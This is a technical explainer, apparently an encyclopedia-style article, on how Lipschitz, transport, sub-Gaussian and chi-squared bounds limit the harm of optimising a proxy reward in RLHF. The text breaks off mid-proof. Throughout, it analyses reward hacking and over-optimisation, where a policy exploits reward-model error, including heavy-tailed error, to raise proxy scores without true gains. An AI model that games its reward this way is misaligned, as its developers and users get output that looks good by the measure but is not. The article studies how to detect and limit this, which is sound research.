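# Lipschitz bounds between proxy and true objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback

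## Proxies, true objectives and Lipschitz conditions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training then shifts the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. These scores are a proxy reward (r̃), a learned or cheaply collected substitute for the true reward (r*). The true reward is the score that would perfectly reflect what people care about, and nobody ever observes it in full.

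Several theorems limit the harm that optimizing a proxy instead of the true objective can do. They rely on Lipschitz conditions, which require that a function's output change by at most a constant times the change in its input. How tightly the theorems limit the harm depends on which function the condition applies to and how large the constant is.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure into three steps. Engineers first fine-tune a pretrained model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model by sampling answers, scoring them, and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, which set the pattern for this procedure, with about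 10,000 instruction examples, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

In ordinary reinforcement learning the reward is a fixed part of the environment, like the score in a game, but in RLHF the designer trains the reward. Each whole response in RLHF gets a single score, with no further steps to plan for, which keeps the mathematics simple. The language model is a policy π that maps each prompt x to a probability distribution over responses y, and the reward is a function r(x, y).

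The reward model learns from choices by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It ties the chance that a rater prefers one response to the difference between two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r̃(x, chosen) − r̃(x, rejected)) over the comparisons. The reward model is usually a language model with one linear layer on top that turns the last token's internal representation into a single number.

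The third step maximises

E[r(x, y)] − λ KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average reward of responses that the policy generates. In the second, π_ref is the reference policy, which is the model before preference training. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses from π. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts more probability on responses that π_ref would rarely give. The KL penalty coefficient λ controls how heavily this divergence is penalised, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

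This problem has an exact solution:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the average of exp(r(x, y)/λ) under the reference policy, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting the formula into the objective for a single prompt gives λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_r, so π_r maximizes the objective.

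If the reference policy gives two possible responses to a prompt probabilities of 90% and 10%, and their rewards are 0 and 1, the second response's probability rises from 10% to 23% at λ = 1, 45% at λ = 0.5 and 94% at λ = 0.2. These probabilities are the same if the two responses have equal true reward and the extra point is entirely reward error, meaning proxy reward minus true reward. An error of size e in favour of one response multiplies its odds by exp(e/λ). This is the mechanism behind over-optimisation, where the proxy reward keeps rising after the true reward has stalled or begun to fall.

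Real training falls short of this ideal policy. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) estimated that the largest possible gain in reward for a seven-billion-parameter model on a safety task was 2.76 on the reward model's scale. Their best runs with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, gained 2.08 and 2.12 over the same range of KL divergence. Theorems about the closed-form solution therefore describe a policy that these algorithms did not reach.

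One cause of reward error is that raters may want something other than the true objective. Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, give the example of raters who favour longer answers even when these are less informative. They also imagine student doctors judging medical advice because experienced doctors cost too much. More data does not correct this kind of error, since even unlimited comparisons from the students would yield at best the policy that is optimal for the students' reward.

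The other cause lies in the comparisons themselves. Only score differences enter the Bradley-Terry formula, so adding a constant to every score for a given prompt changes no predicted preference. This is harmless, because the constant also cancels in the closed-form solution. But a constant that differs between groups of responses can change the policy, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues show with a small construction. Suppose the responses to a prompt fall into two groups, such as those that draw on a web search and those that do not, and raters only compare responses within a group. If the learned reward equals the true reward plus M in the first group and minus M in the second, every predicted preference within a group is unchanged. The training loss therefore stays at its optimum, even though the reward error is M in size everywhere. The trained policy's odds of choosing the first group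 over the second rise by a factor of exp(2M/λ), which for M = 1 is about 7 at λ = 1 and about 55 at λ = 0.5. Comparisons across the two groups would determine the offset, so the example matters only for pipelines that collect few or none. Monteiro Paes and colleagues name four kinds of pipeline that could work this way, but do not count how many do.

### What a Lipschitz constant measures

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L such that

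distance(f(a), f(b)) ≤ L × distance(a, b)

for every pair of inputs a and b. If no finite number will do, f is not Lipschitz. For a smooth function of one real variable, L is the steepest slope anywhere on the graph.

For example, the curve σ from the Bradley-Terry model is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, so its global Lipschitz constant, which has to cover all inputs, is 1/4. When the reward gap between two responses goes from 0 to 0.1, the predicted preference rises from 50% to about 52.5%, almost a quarter of the change in the gap. When the gap goes from 1 to 2, the preference rises by 15 percentage points, below the limit of 25. A local constant covers only the inputs near some point and can be far smaller. Near a gap of 5, it is about 0.007.

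The inverse map, from the preference probability p to the reward gap, is not Lipschitz. It is log(p / (1 − p)), whose slope grows without bound as p approaches 1. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases the gap from 4.6 to 6.9. A reward model can therefore predict preferences almost perfectly and still make noticeable errors in reward where raters are nearly unanimous.

Numbers come with an obvious distance and texts don't. Suppose that a patient asks how to take a medicine, and consider three answers:

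- A: "Take 5 mg twice a day." (reward 0.90)
- B: "Take 50 mg twice a day." (reward 0.10)
- C: "Take 5 mg two times a day." (reward 0.85)

One way to measure the distance between two answers is to count the character edits needed to turn one into the other. Another is to use an embedding network to represent each answer as a vector, then measure the distance between the vectors. The embedding distances below are invented for the example.

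| Pair | Change in reward | Character edits | Reward per edit | Embedding distance | Reward per unit of embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 40 |
| A and C | 0.05 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.75 | 6 | 0.125 | 0.06 | 12.5 |

The Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio in the relevant column, which is 0.8 by character edits and 40 by embedding. These constants describe the same reward in different units, so the smaller one does not mean that the reward is fifty times smoother. If only the two paraphrases, A and C, are compared, the constants drop to 0.01 and 1, which again shows the difference between global and local constants. A third option is to put any two different texts at distance 1. L is then 0.8, the difference between the highest and lowest rewards, and the Lipschitz condition requires only that rewards lie within some range.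 No distance between texts is obviously the right one.

Outputs need a distance too. When the output is a distribution over responses, Zhu and colleagues use λ times the largest absolute log-ratio between the two probabilities of any response. A common alternative is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If one policy produces a dangerous reply once in a million times and another once in a thousand, and they otherwise agree as closely as possible, their total variation distance is about 0.001, which makes them practically identical by that measure. Their log-ratio distance is 6.9λ, and it would be infinite if the first policy never produced the reply.

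For texts there is a further point, which takes away much of the condition's apparent content. Language models have a vocabulary of finite size and, in practice, a cap on length, so there are only finitely many texts. That leaves finitely many pairs. If every pair lies a positive distance apart and every output is finite, each pair has a finite ratio, and the largest of them is the Lipschitz constant. Every reward function on these texts is Lipschitz, including one that assigns scores by rolling dice. (Positive distance does matter. If an embedding sends two texts to the same vector and their scores differ, no constant works.)

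Saying that the reward is Lipschitz therefore rules nothing out unless L is specified. Suppose that rewards run from −10 to 10 and the two closest texts are 0.01 apart. Then L can be as large as 20/0.01 = 2,000. If a theorem limits the change in reward to L times some distance, then with L = 2,000 and a distance of 0.05 the limit is 100. Rewards in this example can never differ by more than 20, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but weaker than what is already known.

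### Five maps under one name

In work on preference training, "Lipschitz" can describe at least five different maps. In the table, "return" means a policy's average true reward. The last column assumes that length is capped, distinct inputs are a positive distance apart, and distances between outputs are finite.

| Map | What a small constant would mean | Does finiteness of the text set guarantee a constant? |
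|---|---|---|
| Response to reward | Similar answers to a prompt get similar scores | Yes |
| Reward function to trained policy's return | Training on a slightly wrong reward costs little true reward | No |
| Proxy policy's output to true policy's output | Where the proxy policy treats two prompts almost alike, so does the true policy | Yes, if prompts with identical proxy outputs also have identical true outputs |
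| Prompt to response distribution | A slight rewording of the prompt changes the distribution of answers only slightly | Yes |
| Model parameters to training objective | A small update to the weights changes the objective only slightly | No |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a bound of the second kind. Zhu and colleagues assume a condition of the third kind, and use the fourth when they estimate how much data a learner would need without a proxy. They measure distance between prompts with a fixed embedding, and note that a general-purpose embedding may not suit every task and can make the constant large.

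In the two rows marked "No", the inputs are real-valued and there are infinitely many of them. A reward function is a list of real numbers, one for each prompt-response pair, and it takes a proof to show that the return varies smoothly with that list. Parameters are also real numbers. Networks multiply the weights of one layer by those of the next, and even the product of two unrestricted numbers has no global Lipschitz constant, so Lipschitz constants for the map from parameters usually hold only while the weights stay within a bounded region.

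A result about one of these maps needs a separate argument before it applies to another. For example, a reward model that gives every answer the same score has L = 0 as a map from response to reward, but it is useless because its reward error varies as much as the true reward does. A proxy that equals the true reward everywhere has no error, yet it changes as sharply between responses as the true reward does. In the dosage example it should change sharply, because one extra zero should lower the reward a lot.

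A smooth reward sometimes implies a smooth policy. Suppose that, for every fixed response, the reward changes by at most L times the distance between two prompts, and that the reference policy gives each response the same probability under both prompts. In the closed-form solution, the log-probability of any response then changes by at most 2L/λ times that distance, with one L/λ from the exponential and another from Z(x). This argument requires smoothness in the prompt, whereas the first row of the table concerns smoothness in the response, and it also requires the extra assumption about the reference policy. At λ = 0.05, a reward constant of 1 gives a log-probability constant of 40.

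Three questions therefore apply to any bound of this type. What does it assume, about which map and under which distances? What follows from the assumption, and is that stronger than what the range of the reward already implies? Has anyone checked the assumption on a real model, by proof or measurement?

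## Bounding the damage by how far the policy has moved

A policy starts preference training as a copy of the reference policy and then drifts from it. If the reward error differs little between similar responses, a small drift cannot change the average error much, so most of the gain in proxy reward must reflect a gain in true reward. This is the simplest use of a Lipschitz condition in RLHF, and the proof takes a few lines.

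### The transport bound

Fix a prompt. Let the proxy gain be the trained policy's average proxy reward minus the reference policy's, and let the true gain be the same difference in true reward. Writing e for the reward error, r̃ − r*,

true gain = proxy gain − (average e under π − average e under π_ref).

Only the change in average error matters.

To limit the change, pair each response y from the trained policy with a response y′ from the reference policy, in any way that respects both distributions. The change in average error is then the average of e(y) − e(y′) over the pairs. If e is L-Lipschitz in the response, no pair contributes more than L times the distance between y and y′. The cheapest pairing has an average distance of W1, the transport distance between the two policies, so

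true gain ≥ proxy gain − L × W1(π, π_ref).

Improving this bound requires further assumptions. By Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality, a classical theorem about optimal transport, the W1 distance between two distributions is the largest difference between a 1-Lipschitz function's averages under them. For any pair of policies, some L-Lipschitz error therefore reaches the bound.

If L = 0.2 and the proxy gain is 1.0, the true gain at W1 = 3 is at least 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4. At W1 = 5 the guaranteed gain is zero, and beyond that the true reward may have fallen below its starting value. If the proxy gain grows more slowly as the policy moves, the guaranteed gain peaks where the increase in proxy reward per unit of distance falls to L. The resulting curve looks like over-optimisation, but it shows only a lower bound, and the true reward may still be rising.

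L is the Lipschitz constant of the error, not of the proxy. It is at most the sum of the proxy's constant and the true reward's constant. Researchers can probe the proxy's constant, but measuring the true reward's requires access to the true reward. In the dosage example, a proxy that scores both "5 mg" and "50 mg" at 0.90 has an error of 0 on the first and 0.80 on the second, so L is at least 0.8 per character edit. If L is 0.8, a proxy gain of 1.0 no longer guarantees any gain in true reward once responses have moved by an average of 1.25 character edits.

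Duality also bounds the proxy gain by the proxy's Lipschitz constant times W1, so the guarantee can be positive only if the error has a smaller Lipschitz constant than the proxy.

### From a KL budget to a transport budget

Computing W1 between two language models' distributions over whole responses is impractical, whereas the KL divergence is easy to estimate from log-probabilities and most training already penalises it. If no two responses are more than D apart, a limit on KL implies a limit on W1:

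W1 ≤ D√(KL/2).

The proof first pairs responses from the two policies so that they match as often as possible. The paired responses then differ with probability equal to the total variation distance between the policies. Differing responses are at most D apart, so W1 is at most D times the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by √(KL/2).

Both steps loosen the bound, the first more than the second. In the earlier example of two responses with proxy rewards 0 and 1, training at λ = 0.5 raised the second response's probability from 10% to 45%. The total variation is 0.35 and the KL divergence is 0.41. Suppose that the two responses are only 0.5 apart, that D is 10, and that L is 0.2. The actual transport distance is 0.175, so the bound subtracts 0.035 from a proxy gain of 0.35. Going through KL gives W1 ≤ 4.5 and subtracts 0.90, which is more than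 the whole gain, so the bound no longer guarantees any improvement. KL divergence doesn't depend on the distances between responses, so a bound based on it has to assume that all the probability that moved went the full distance D.

The Lipschitz condition is no longer needed here. If all the errors lie within a range of width B, the same argument gives a deduction of B√(KL/2) without using a distance between texts. B is never more than L × D, so using a Lipschitz constant cannot improve the result.

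Pinsker's inequality is loose at higher divergences. It bounds total variation by √(KL/2), which reaches 1 at a KL of 2 nats (units of the natural logarithm). Total variation never exceeds 1, so the bound is vacuous from there on. Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, has a KL divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, and this limit passes 2 nats at n = 20. The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality replaces √(KL/2) with √(1 − exp(−KL)), which stays below 1 but is already 0.93 at 2 nats.

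### Penalising transport distance directly

If transport distance limits the damage, training could penalise it instead of KL. Na, Na and colleagues (2026) built such a penalty in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, but for a different reason. They object that KL compares each token's probabilities separately, so it penalises replacing the reference policy's "cat" with "kitten" as much as replacing it with "table".

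The penalty compares the two policies' distributions over the next token. It weights each movement of probability from one token to another by the distance between the tokens' embeddings in the reference model. Solving this transport problem exactly over a full vocabulary is too slow, so the method adds an entropy term that allows a fast iterative solution. The solution gives each token its own penalty, which training subtracts from the reward when that token is sampled. The method also restricts the calculation to each token's 512 nearest neighbours and each policy's 128 most likely tokens. A training step is 2.5% slower than with KL.

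Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to summarise posts and hold helpful conversations, using either a transport penalty or a KL penalty. GPT-4 compared the answers, and the transport-trained model won 60.8% of comparisons on summaries and 61.6% on dialogue. With a seven-billion-parameter model, the win rate on summaries was 53.2%. Each 2B win rate is an average over five samples of 50 prompts, and each method used the penalty weight that performed best in a search. The results show that a transport penalty is practical and may help, but they don't test the bound, because a win rate measures the quality of the answers and not the gap between proxy gain and true gain.

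The penalty also differs from the bound in what it measures. If the embedding places "5" close to "50", swapping them adds little to the penalty, although the true reward may change a great deal. The bound uses the distance between whole responses, while the penalty sums the distances between next-token distributions at each step.

### Small differences over many steps

Research on Lipschitz Markov decision processes centers on how differences at single steps add up. In a Markov decision process, an agent moves between states by taking actions and collects rewards. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The process is Lipschitz if nearby states and actions give similar rewards and lead to next-state distributions that are close in transport distance.

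*On the Locality of Action Domination in Sequential Decision Making* (Rachelson and Lagoudakis, 2010) used these conditions to show when the long-run value of an action is itself Lipschitz. Roughly, if a difference grows by at most a factor K per step and the agent discounts the future by γ, the value has a Lipschitz constant of L/(1 − γK), provided that γK is below 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) applied the idea to errors in a learned model of the environment. A one-step transport error of Δ becomes at most Δ(1 + K + … + Kⁿ⁻¹) after n steps. *DeepMDP* (Gelada and colleagues, 2019) used bounds of this type to train a compact model of the environment. The training minimises the model's errors in reward and in transitions, which together bound the error in its values.

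The limit is very sensitive to K. With Δ = 0.01 and 100 steps, it is 0.1 for K = 0.9 but about 1,400 for K = 1.1. A single token such as "not" can redirect the rest of an answer, so there is no obvious reason to expect K below 1 for text. RLHF usually avoids the problem by treating a whole response as one action, but this again requires a distance between whole responses.

### Replacing the distance with a limit on the error

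Other bounds assume that the error is rarely large under the reference policy, and measure how far the policy has moved using a divergence that depends only on probabilities. They therefore don't need a distance between texts. Like the transport bound, each has the form of the proxy gain minus the size of the error times the size of the move.

| Assumption about the reward error | Deduction from the proxy gain | When the deduction becomes large |
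|---|---|---|
| L-Lipschitz in the response | L × W1 | A small edit can change the error sharply |
| All values within a range B | B√(KL/2) | The KL divergence approaches 2 nats |
| Tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, with scale s | s√(2 KL) | The error has a wide spread or the KL is high |
| Standard deviation s under the reference policy | s√χ² | The trained policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives |

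The third row comes from *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024), which proves that for any reward that is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, a policy's gain in reward over the reference policy grows at most like √KL. Sub-Gaussian means that for every t, the average of exp(t × (reward − mean)) is at most exp(t²s²/2), its value for a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The Donsker-Varadhan inequality bounds t times the gain by KL plus the logarithm of that average. So the gain is at most KL/t + ts²/2 for every positive t, and minimizing over t gives the bound s√(2 KL).

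This upper bound can be applied to the proxy reward, the true reward or the reward error. For the proxy reward, it limits the gain possible at a given KL divergence, which fits the √KL growth found in earlier experiments. For the true reward, it limits the benefit of training, and for the reward error it limits the damage, which gives the deduction in the table. If s is 0.5, the deduction is 1.0 at 2 nats and 2.0 at 8 nats. An error confined to a range of width B is always sub-Gaussian with s no larger than B/2, so the second row is a special case of the third. Mroueh also uses a different divergence to give tighter limits when something is known about the tails of the reward under the trained policy.

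The sub-Gaussian bound doesn't require a distance between responses, but it does require information about extreme errors. A developer can sample thousands of responses and learn the spread of their errors without learning how often an error a thousand times the usual size occurs.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The sub-Gaussian assumption matters because a KL penalty may give no protection without some limit on the tails, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every positive t. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

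Suppose that the reward error exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x above 1. If the policy changes so that 1% of its responses have errors above 1,000, with the same distribution above that threshold as before, the average error rises by about 15 and the KL divergence is 0.15. If instead only 0.01% of responses have errors above 100,000, the average error still rises by about 15, but the KL divergence is only 0.002. It is smaller because the log-ratio of probabilities increases a little, while the fraction of responses it applies to falls a hundredfold. With a standard normal error, giving 1% of responses errors above 1,000 would take a KL divergence of about 5,000.

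If the true reward has light tails, its average cannot change much when the KL divergence is tiny. The policy's proxy reward can then be arbitrarily high with almost no gain in true reward. "Catastrophic Goodhart" names this outcome after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and shows that the result also holds for language models, where each token is appended to the text and the reward depends only on the finished response.

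If the error is L-Lipschitz, a policy that raises the average error by 15 must have moved a transport distance of at least 15/L, however few responses it changed. A transport penalty would therefore detect the change that a KL penalty misses, provided L is small enough for the bound to be useful.

Strictly, the scores of a real reward model cannot be heavy-tailed, because there are finitely many texts to score and the scores are therefore bounded. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as heavy-tailed in practice if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well. They examined two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal and Starling's were ambiguous. On 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat, which are closer to what a policy would produce, Starling's scores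 looked light-tailed.

They also searched for token sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. The best one was so improbable under Llama that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats, for a gain in average reward of only about 0.02. This is decent evidence that these two reward models don't have the problem, though a stronger search might find worse inputs. The evidence is also about the proxy reward rather than the error, and a light-tailed proxy reward makes a light-tailed error likely but not certain.

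Light tails alone do not guarantee a good outcome either. Kwa and colleagues show that the true reward grows without limit as λ shrinks if it and the error are both light-tailed, the two are independent, and the true reward has no upper limit. Independence matters because the factor exp(r̃/λ) in the closed-form policy splits into exp(r*/λ) × exp(e/λ). When r* and e are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of r*, so training selects for true reward as strongly as it would with a perfect proxy.

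Independence is a strong assumption, and seemingly mild substitutes for it fail. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every level of true reward, and its tails are light. But very high proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors, so the average true reward of responses above a proxy threshold approaches zero as the threshold rises. The paper suggests that dependence of this general kind, rather than heavy tails, may explain the over-optimisation measured in other work.

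### Correlated proxies and the chi-squared bound

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) observe in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy because it tracks what they want on ordinary behaviour. They assume only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ on responses from the reference policy. The two may differ greatly on responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

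Let σ* and σ̃ be the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the reference policy. The theorem states that

true gain/σ* ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain/σ̃ − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the sum over responses of (π − π_ref)²/π_ref, averaged over prompts. The trained policy must give zero probability to any response the reference policy never produces.

To prove the theorem, let z̃ and z* be the proxy and true rewards, shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not account for is u = z̃ − ρz*, which has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ². Moving from π_ref to π changes the average of u by the sum of (π − π_ref) × u. Each term in this sum is the product of √π_ref × u and (π − π_ref)/√π_ref, so by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality the sum is at most √(1 − ρ²) × √χ² in absolute value. Solving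 for the change in z* gives the theorem.

Despite the factor 1/ρ, a worse proxy lowers the maximum guarantee, because the same inequality limits the proxy gain. The guarantee is at most (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ times √χ², which is 0.27√χ² at ρ = 0.5 and 0.63√χ² at ρ = 0.9.

This bound replaces a worst-case assumption with one about averages. A single pair of responses can make a Lipschitz constant very large, but it barely affects a correlation. The assumption is also much easier to check than smoothness, because a developer could estimate ρ by having trusted experts score a sample of ordinary responses. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that if a proxy's mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then ρ is at least 1 − ε.

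The drawback is that χ² rises much faster than KL divergence when the policy makes rare responses more common. Suppose that the reference policy gives some response once in a million times and the trained policy gives it once in a hundred. The KL divergence is about 0.08, but χ² is about 100. In the heavy-tailed example above, χ² is about 100,000 for the first shift and ten million for the second, even though KL approaches zero. Because χ² grows in such cases, the theorem needs only a finite variance and no other condition on the tails.

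Sometimes the guarantee cannot rise above zero. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every ρ between 0 and 1 there is a case where some policy improves both rewards and yet the bound is never positive. For ρ = 0.5 their construction is small enough to write out. On two thirds of prompts, the reference policy gives a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise. On the remaining prompts it always gives the same answer. The three outcomes are equally likely:

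| Outcome | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1 | 1 |
| Bad answer | −1 | 0 |
| Fixed answer | 0 | −1 |

Always giving the good answer raises the true reward by 0.82 standard deviations, but the lower bound on that gain is −0.60. The bound stays negative for smaller steps, because the proxy gain and √χ² shrink in proportion.

This obstacle is less serious for ordinary RLHF. The low correlation in the example comes entirely from the proxy's low score on the fixed answer, which cannot affect training because that prompt has no other answer. Subtracting each prompt's average from both rewards leaves every gain unchanged, raises the correlation to 1, and makes the bound exact. More generally, if the centred rewards are positively correlated, a small enough step that raises each response's probability in proportion to its centred proxy score is guaranteed to increase the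 true reward. There may still be no guarantee for a step large enough to be worth taking.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested chi-squared penalties in an RLHF experiment. The policy was a fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, and the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters. A gold reward model with eight billion parameters stood in for the true reward. The reference policy had a gold reward of 16.37, compared with 9.16 after training without a penalty. The table gives the median over five runs for some of the penalty coefficients.

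| Penalty coefficient | Gold reward with χ² penalty | Gold reward with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 9.20 | 8.80 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 | 8.84 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 | 12.73 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 | 16.81 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 | 16.52 |
| 0.8 | 16.13 | 16.25 |

The best results are close, at 16.94 for χ² and 16.81 for KL, and the KL runs varied by more than that difference. The advantage of χ² is that it works over a wider range of coefficients. It beat the reference policy at every coefficient tested from 0.0008 to 0.08, while KL did so at only two of the nine settings. When GPT-4o-mini compared the best-tuned policies with the reference policy, the χ² runs won between 52% and 54% of the time. The KL runs had a median win rate of 51.5%, but one won only 12% of the time.

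The experiment supports the idea that a penalty should be large for responses that the reference policy rarely gives. However, the penalty used in training was χ², while the theorem subtracts the square root of χ², so the experiment does not test the theorem itself.

Treating a response as a single action matters here too. When an agent acts over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on differences between the policies' action probabilities cannot guarantee improvement, whichever divergence it uses from the family that includes KL and χ². The penalty has to compare how often the two policies reach each situation, because small changes in action can lead to very different situations.

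### Planning for the worst true reward

The chi-squared bound holds for every true reward with the right correlation, but it is not the best bound with that property. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, compute the exact worst case. They consider all true rewards that have correlation ρ with the proxy and a given mean and variance under the reference policy, find the one under which the trained policy does worst, and train the policy to do as well as possible against it. With m for the proxy gain in standard deviations, they obtain

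true gain/σ* ≥ ρm − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − m²).

The worst-case true reward is low on responses whose probability has risen by more than their proxy scores account for. The newer bound is never weaker than the chi-squared bound, because it subtracts from χ² the part of the policy's movement that the proxy gain explains. But both bounds are positive exactly when m/√χ² exceeds √(1 − ρ²), so the newer one strengthens guarantees that were already positive without giving a positive guarantee for any more policies.

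Best-of-n sampling shows what the condition demands. If proxy scores are normally distributed, m and χ² depend only on n:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | χ² | Proxy gain (standard deviations) | Smallest correlation with a positive guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.3 | 1.03 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 7.3 | 1.77 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 31 | 2.34 | 0.91 |

At n = 16 and ρ = 0.9, the chi-squared bound guarantees a true gain of 0.66 standard deviations, and the worst-case version guarantees 0.70. If the two rewards were jointly normal, the actual gain would be 1.59, and it would be positive for any positive correlation. The guarantees are lower because they must hold for every true reward with that correlation, including ones that give low scores to exactly the responses the policy has come to prefer.

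Liu and colleagues trained their policies for worst-case reward, and report that they had better worst-case rewards than those of Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's method in several environments. Their policies also had higher average reward and less variation over a large range of correlations, which is more informative because they were not trained for it directly. Liu and colleagues also offer a second version of their method for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, which rules out many of the contrived worst cases. For open-ended text, nobody has a list of features known to determine the true reward.

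## Bounding lost true reward by the error of the reward model

A policy trained on a proxy may gain true reward yet still earn much less of it than a policy trained on the true reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues bound this shortfall without using a distance between texts. Their Lipschitz condition applies to the map from a reward function to the true reward of the policy trained on it. Two reward functions are close if their scores differ little, on average, over responses from the reference policy. The results hold for one prompt at a time and assume that training finds the exact closed-form policy.

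### The gain as a covariance

Training on a reward r multiplies the reference probability of each response y by a weight, w(y) = exp(r(y)/λ)/Z. The weights average 1 under the reference policy. To get the trained policy's average of any score s, take the reference policy's average of w × s. Subtracting the reference policy's average of s leaves

gain in s = Cov_ref(s, w),

where the covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages. The score s can be r itself, or it can be the true reward when r is a proxy.

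In the earlier example of two responses with reference probabilities of 90% and 10% and rewards of 0 and 1, the weights at λ = 0.5 are 0.61 and 4.51. The average of reward times weight is 0.1 × 4.51 = 0.45, and the product of the averages is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The gain is the difference, 0.35, which matches the second response's rise in probability from 10% to 45%.

When s is r, the gain also equals λ times the Jeffreys divergence between the trained policy and the reference policy, which is the sum of the KL divergences in each direction. In the example, these are 0.41 and 0.29, and half their sum is again 0.35. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say that this disproves the √KL growth reported in earlier work, but that claim is too strong. If the reward is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, their formula gives a gain of σ²/λ at a KL divergence of σ²/(2λ²), so the gain is exactly σ√(2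 KL).

The covariance uses only averages under the reference policy, so a developer can estimate it before training by sampling responses and scoring them. In the paper's experiments, about 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough. Small values of λ need more because a few high-scoring samples receive most of the weight. If trusted experts score the same samples, the developer can also use the formula to forecast how much true reward optimizing the proxy will produce. But the forecast omits responses missing from the sample, which can determine the outcome when λ is small.

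### The exact loss

Let π* be the policy trained on the true reward and π̃ the policy trained on the proxy, both at the same λ. The loss is π*'s average true reward minus π̃'s. Using the covariance formula for each policy and subtracting gives the paper's Proposition 3:

loss = Cov_ref(r*, w* × (1 − exp(e/λ)/A)).

Here w* is the weight from training on the true reward, e is the reward error, and A is the average of exp(e/λ) under π*. The same quantity is easier to read as a covariance under π*:

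loss = −Cov_π*(r*, exp(e/λ)/A).

The loss is positive when the errors favour responses that are worse than π*'s average.

Errors in the reward model can raise the average true reward. If the proxy is twice the true reward, training on it at λ gives the same policy as training on the true reward at λ/2. That policy has a higher average true reward than π* and a larger KL divergence. This is possible because π* maximises true reward minus the KL penalty, not true reward alone.

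The loss in true reward cannot exceed the range of the true reward. For small errors e in the reward model, the loss is roughly −Cov_π*(r*, e)/λ, which is linear in the error and in 1/λ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the loss as growing exponentially as λ falls, but this is right only for the odds of a single response.

### The Lipschitz bound

Proposition 4, which the paper calls a "deterministic Lipschitz bound", replaces the exact formula with three simple quantities:

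|loss| ≤ (W/λ) × sd(r*) × RMS(e).

Here sd(r*) is the standard deviation of the true reward under the reference policy, and RMS(e) is the root-mean-square reward error under the same policy. W is the largest weight that any response receives while the reward changes gradually from r* to r̃.

The proof starts from the difference of the two covariances, Cov_ref(r*, w* − w̃), where w̃ is the weight from training on the proxy. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds this difference by sd(r*) × sd(w* − w̃), so the remaining step is to bound sd(w* − w̃).

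To find one, take the rewards r_t = r* + t × e, with t running from 0 to 1, and let π_t and w_t be the corresponding policy and weights. As t increases, the weight of a response changes at the rate

w_t(y) × (e(y) − ē_t)/λ,

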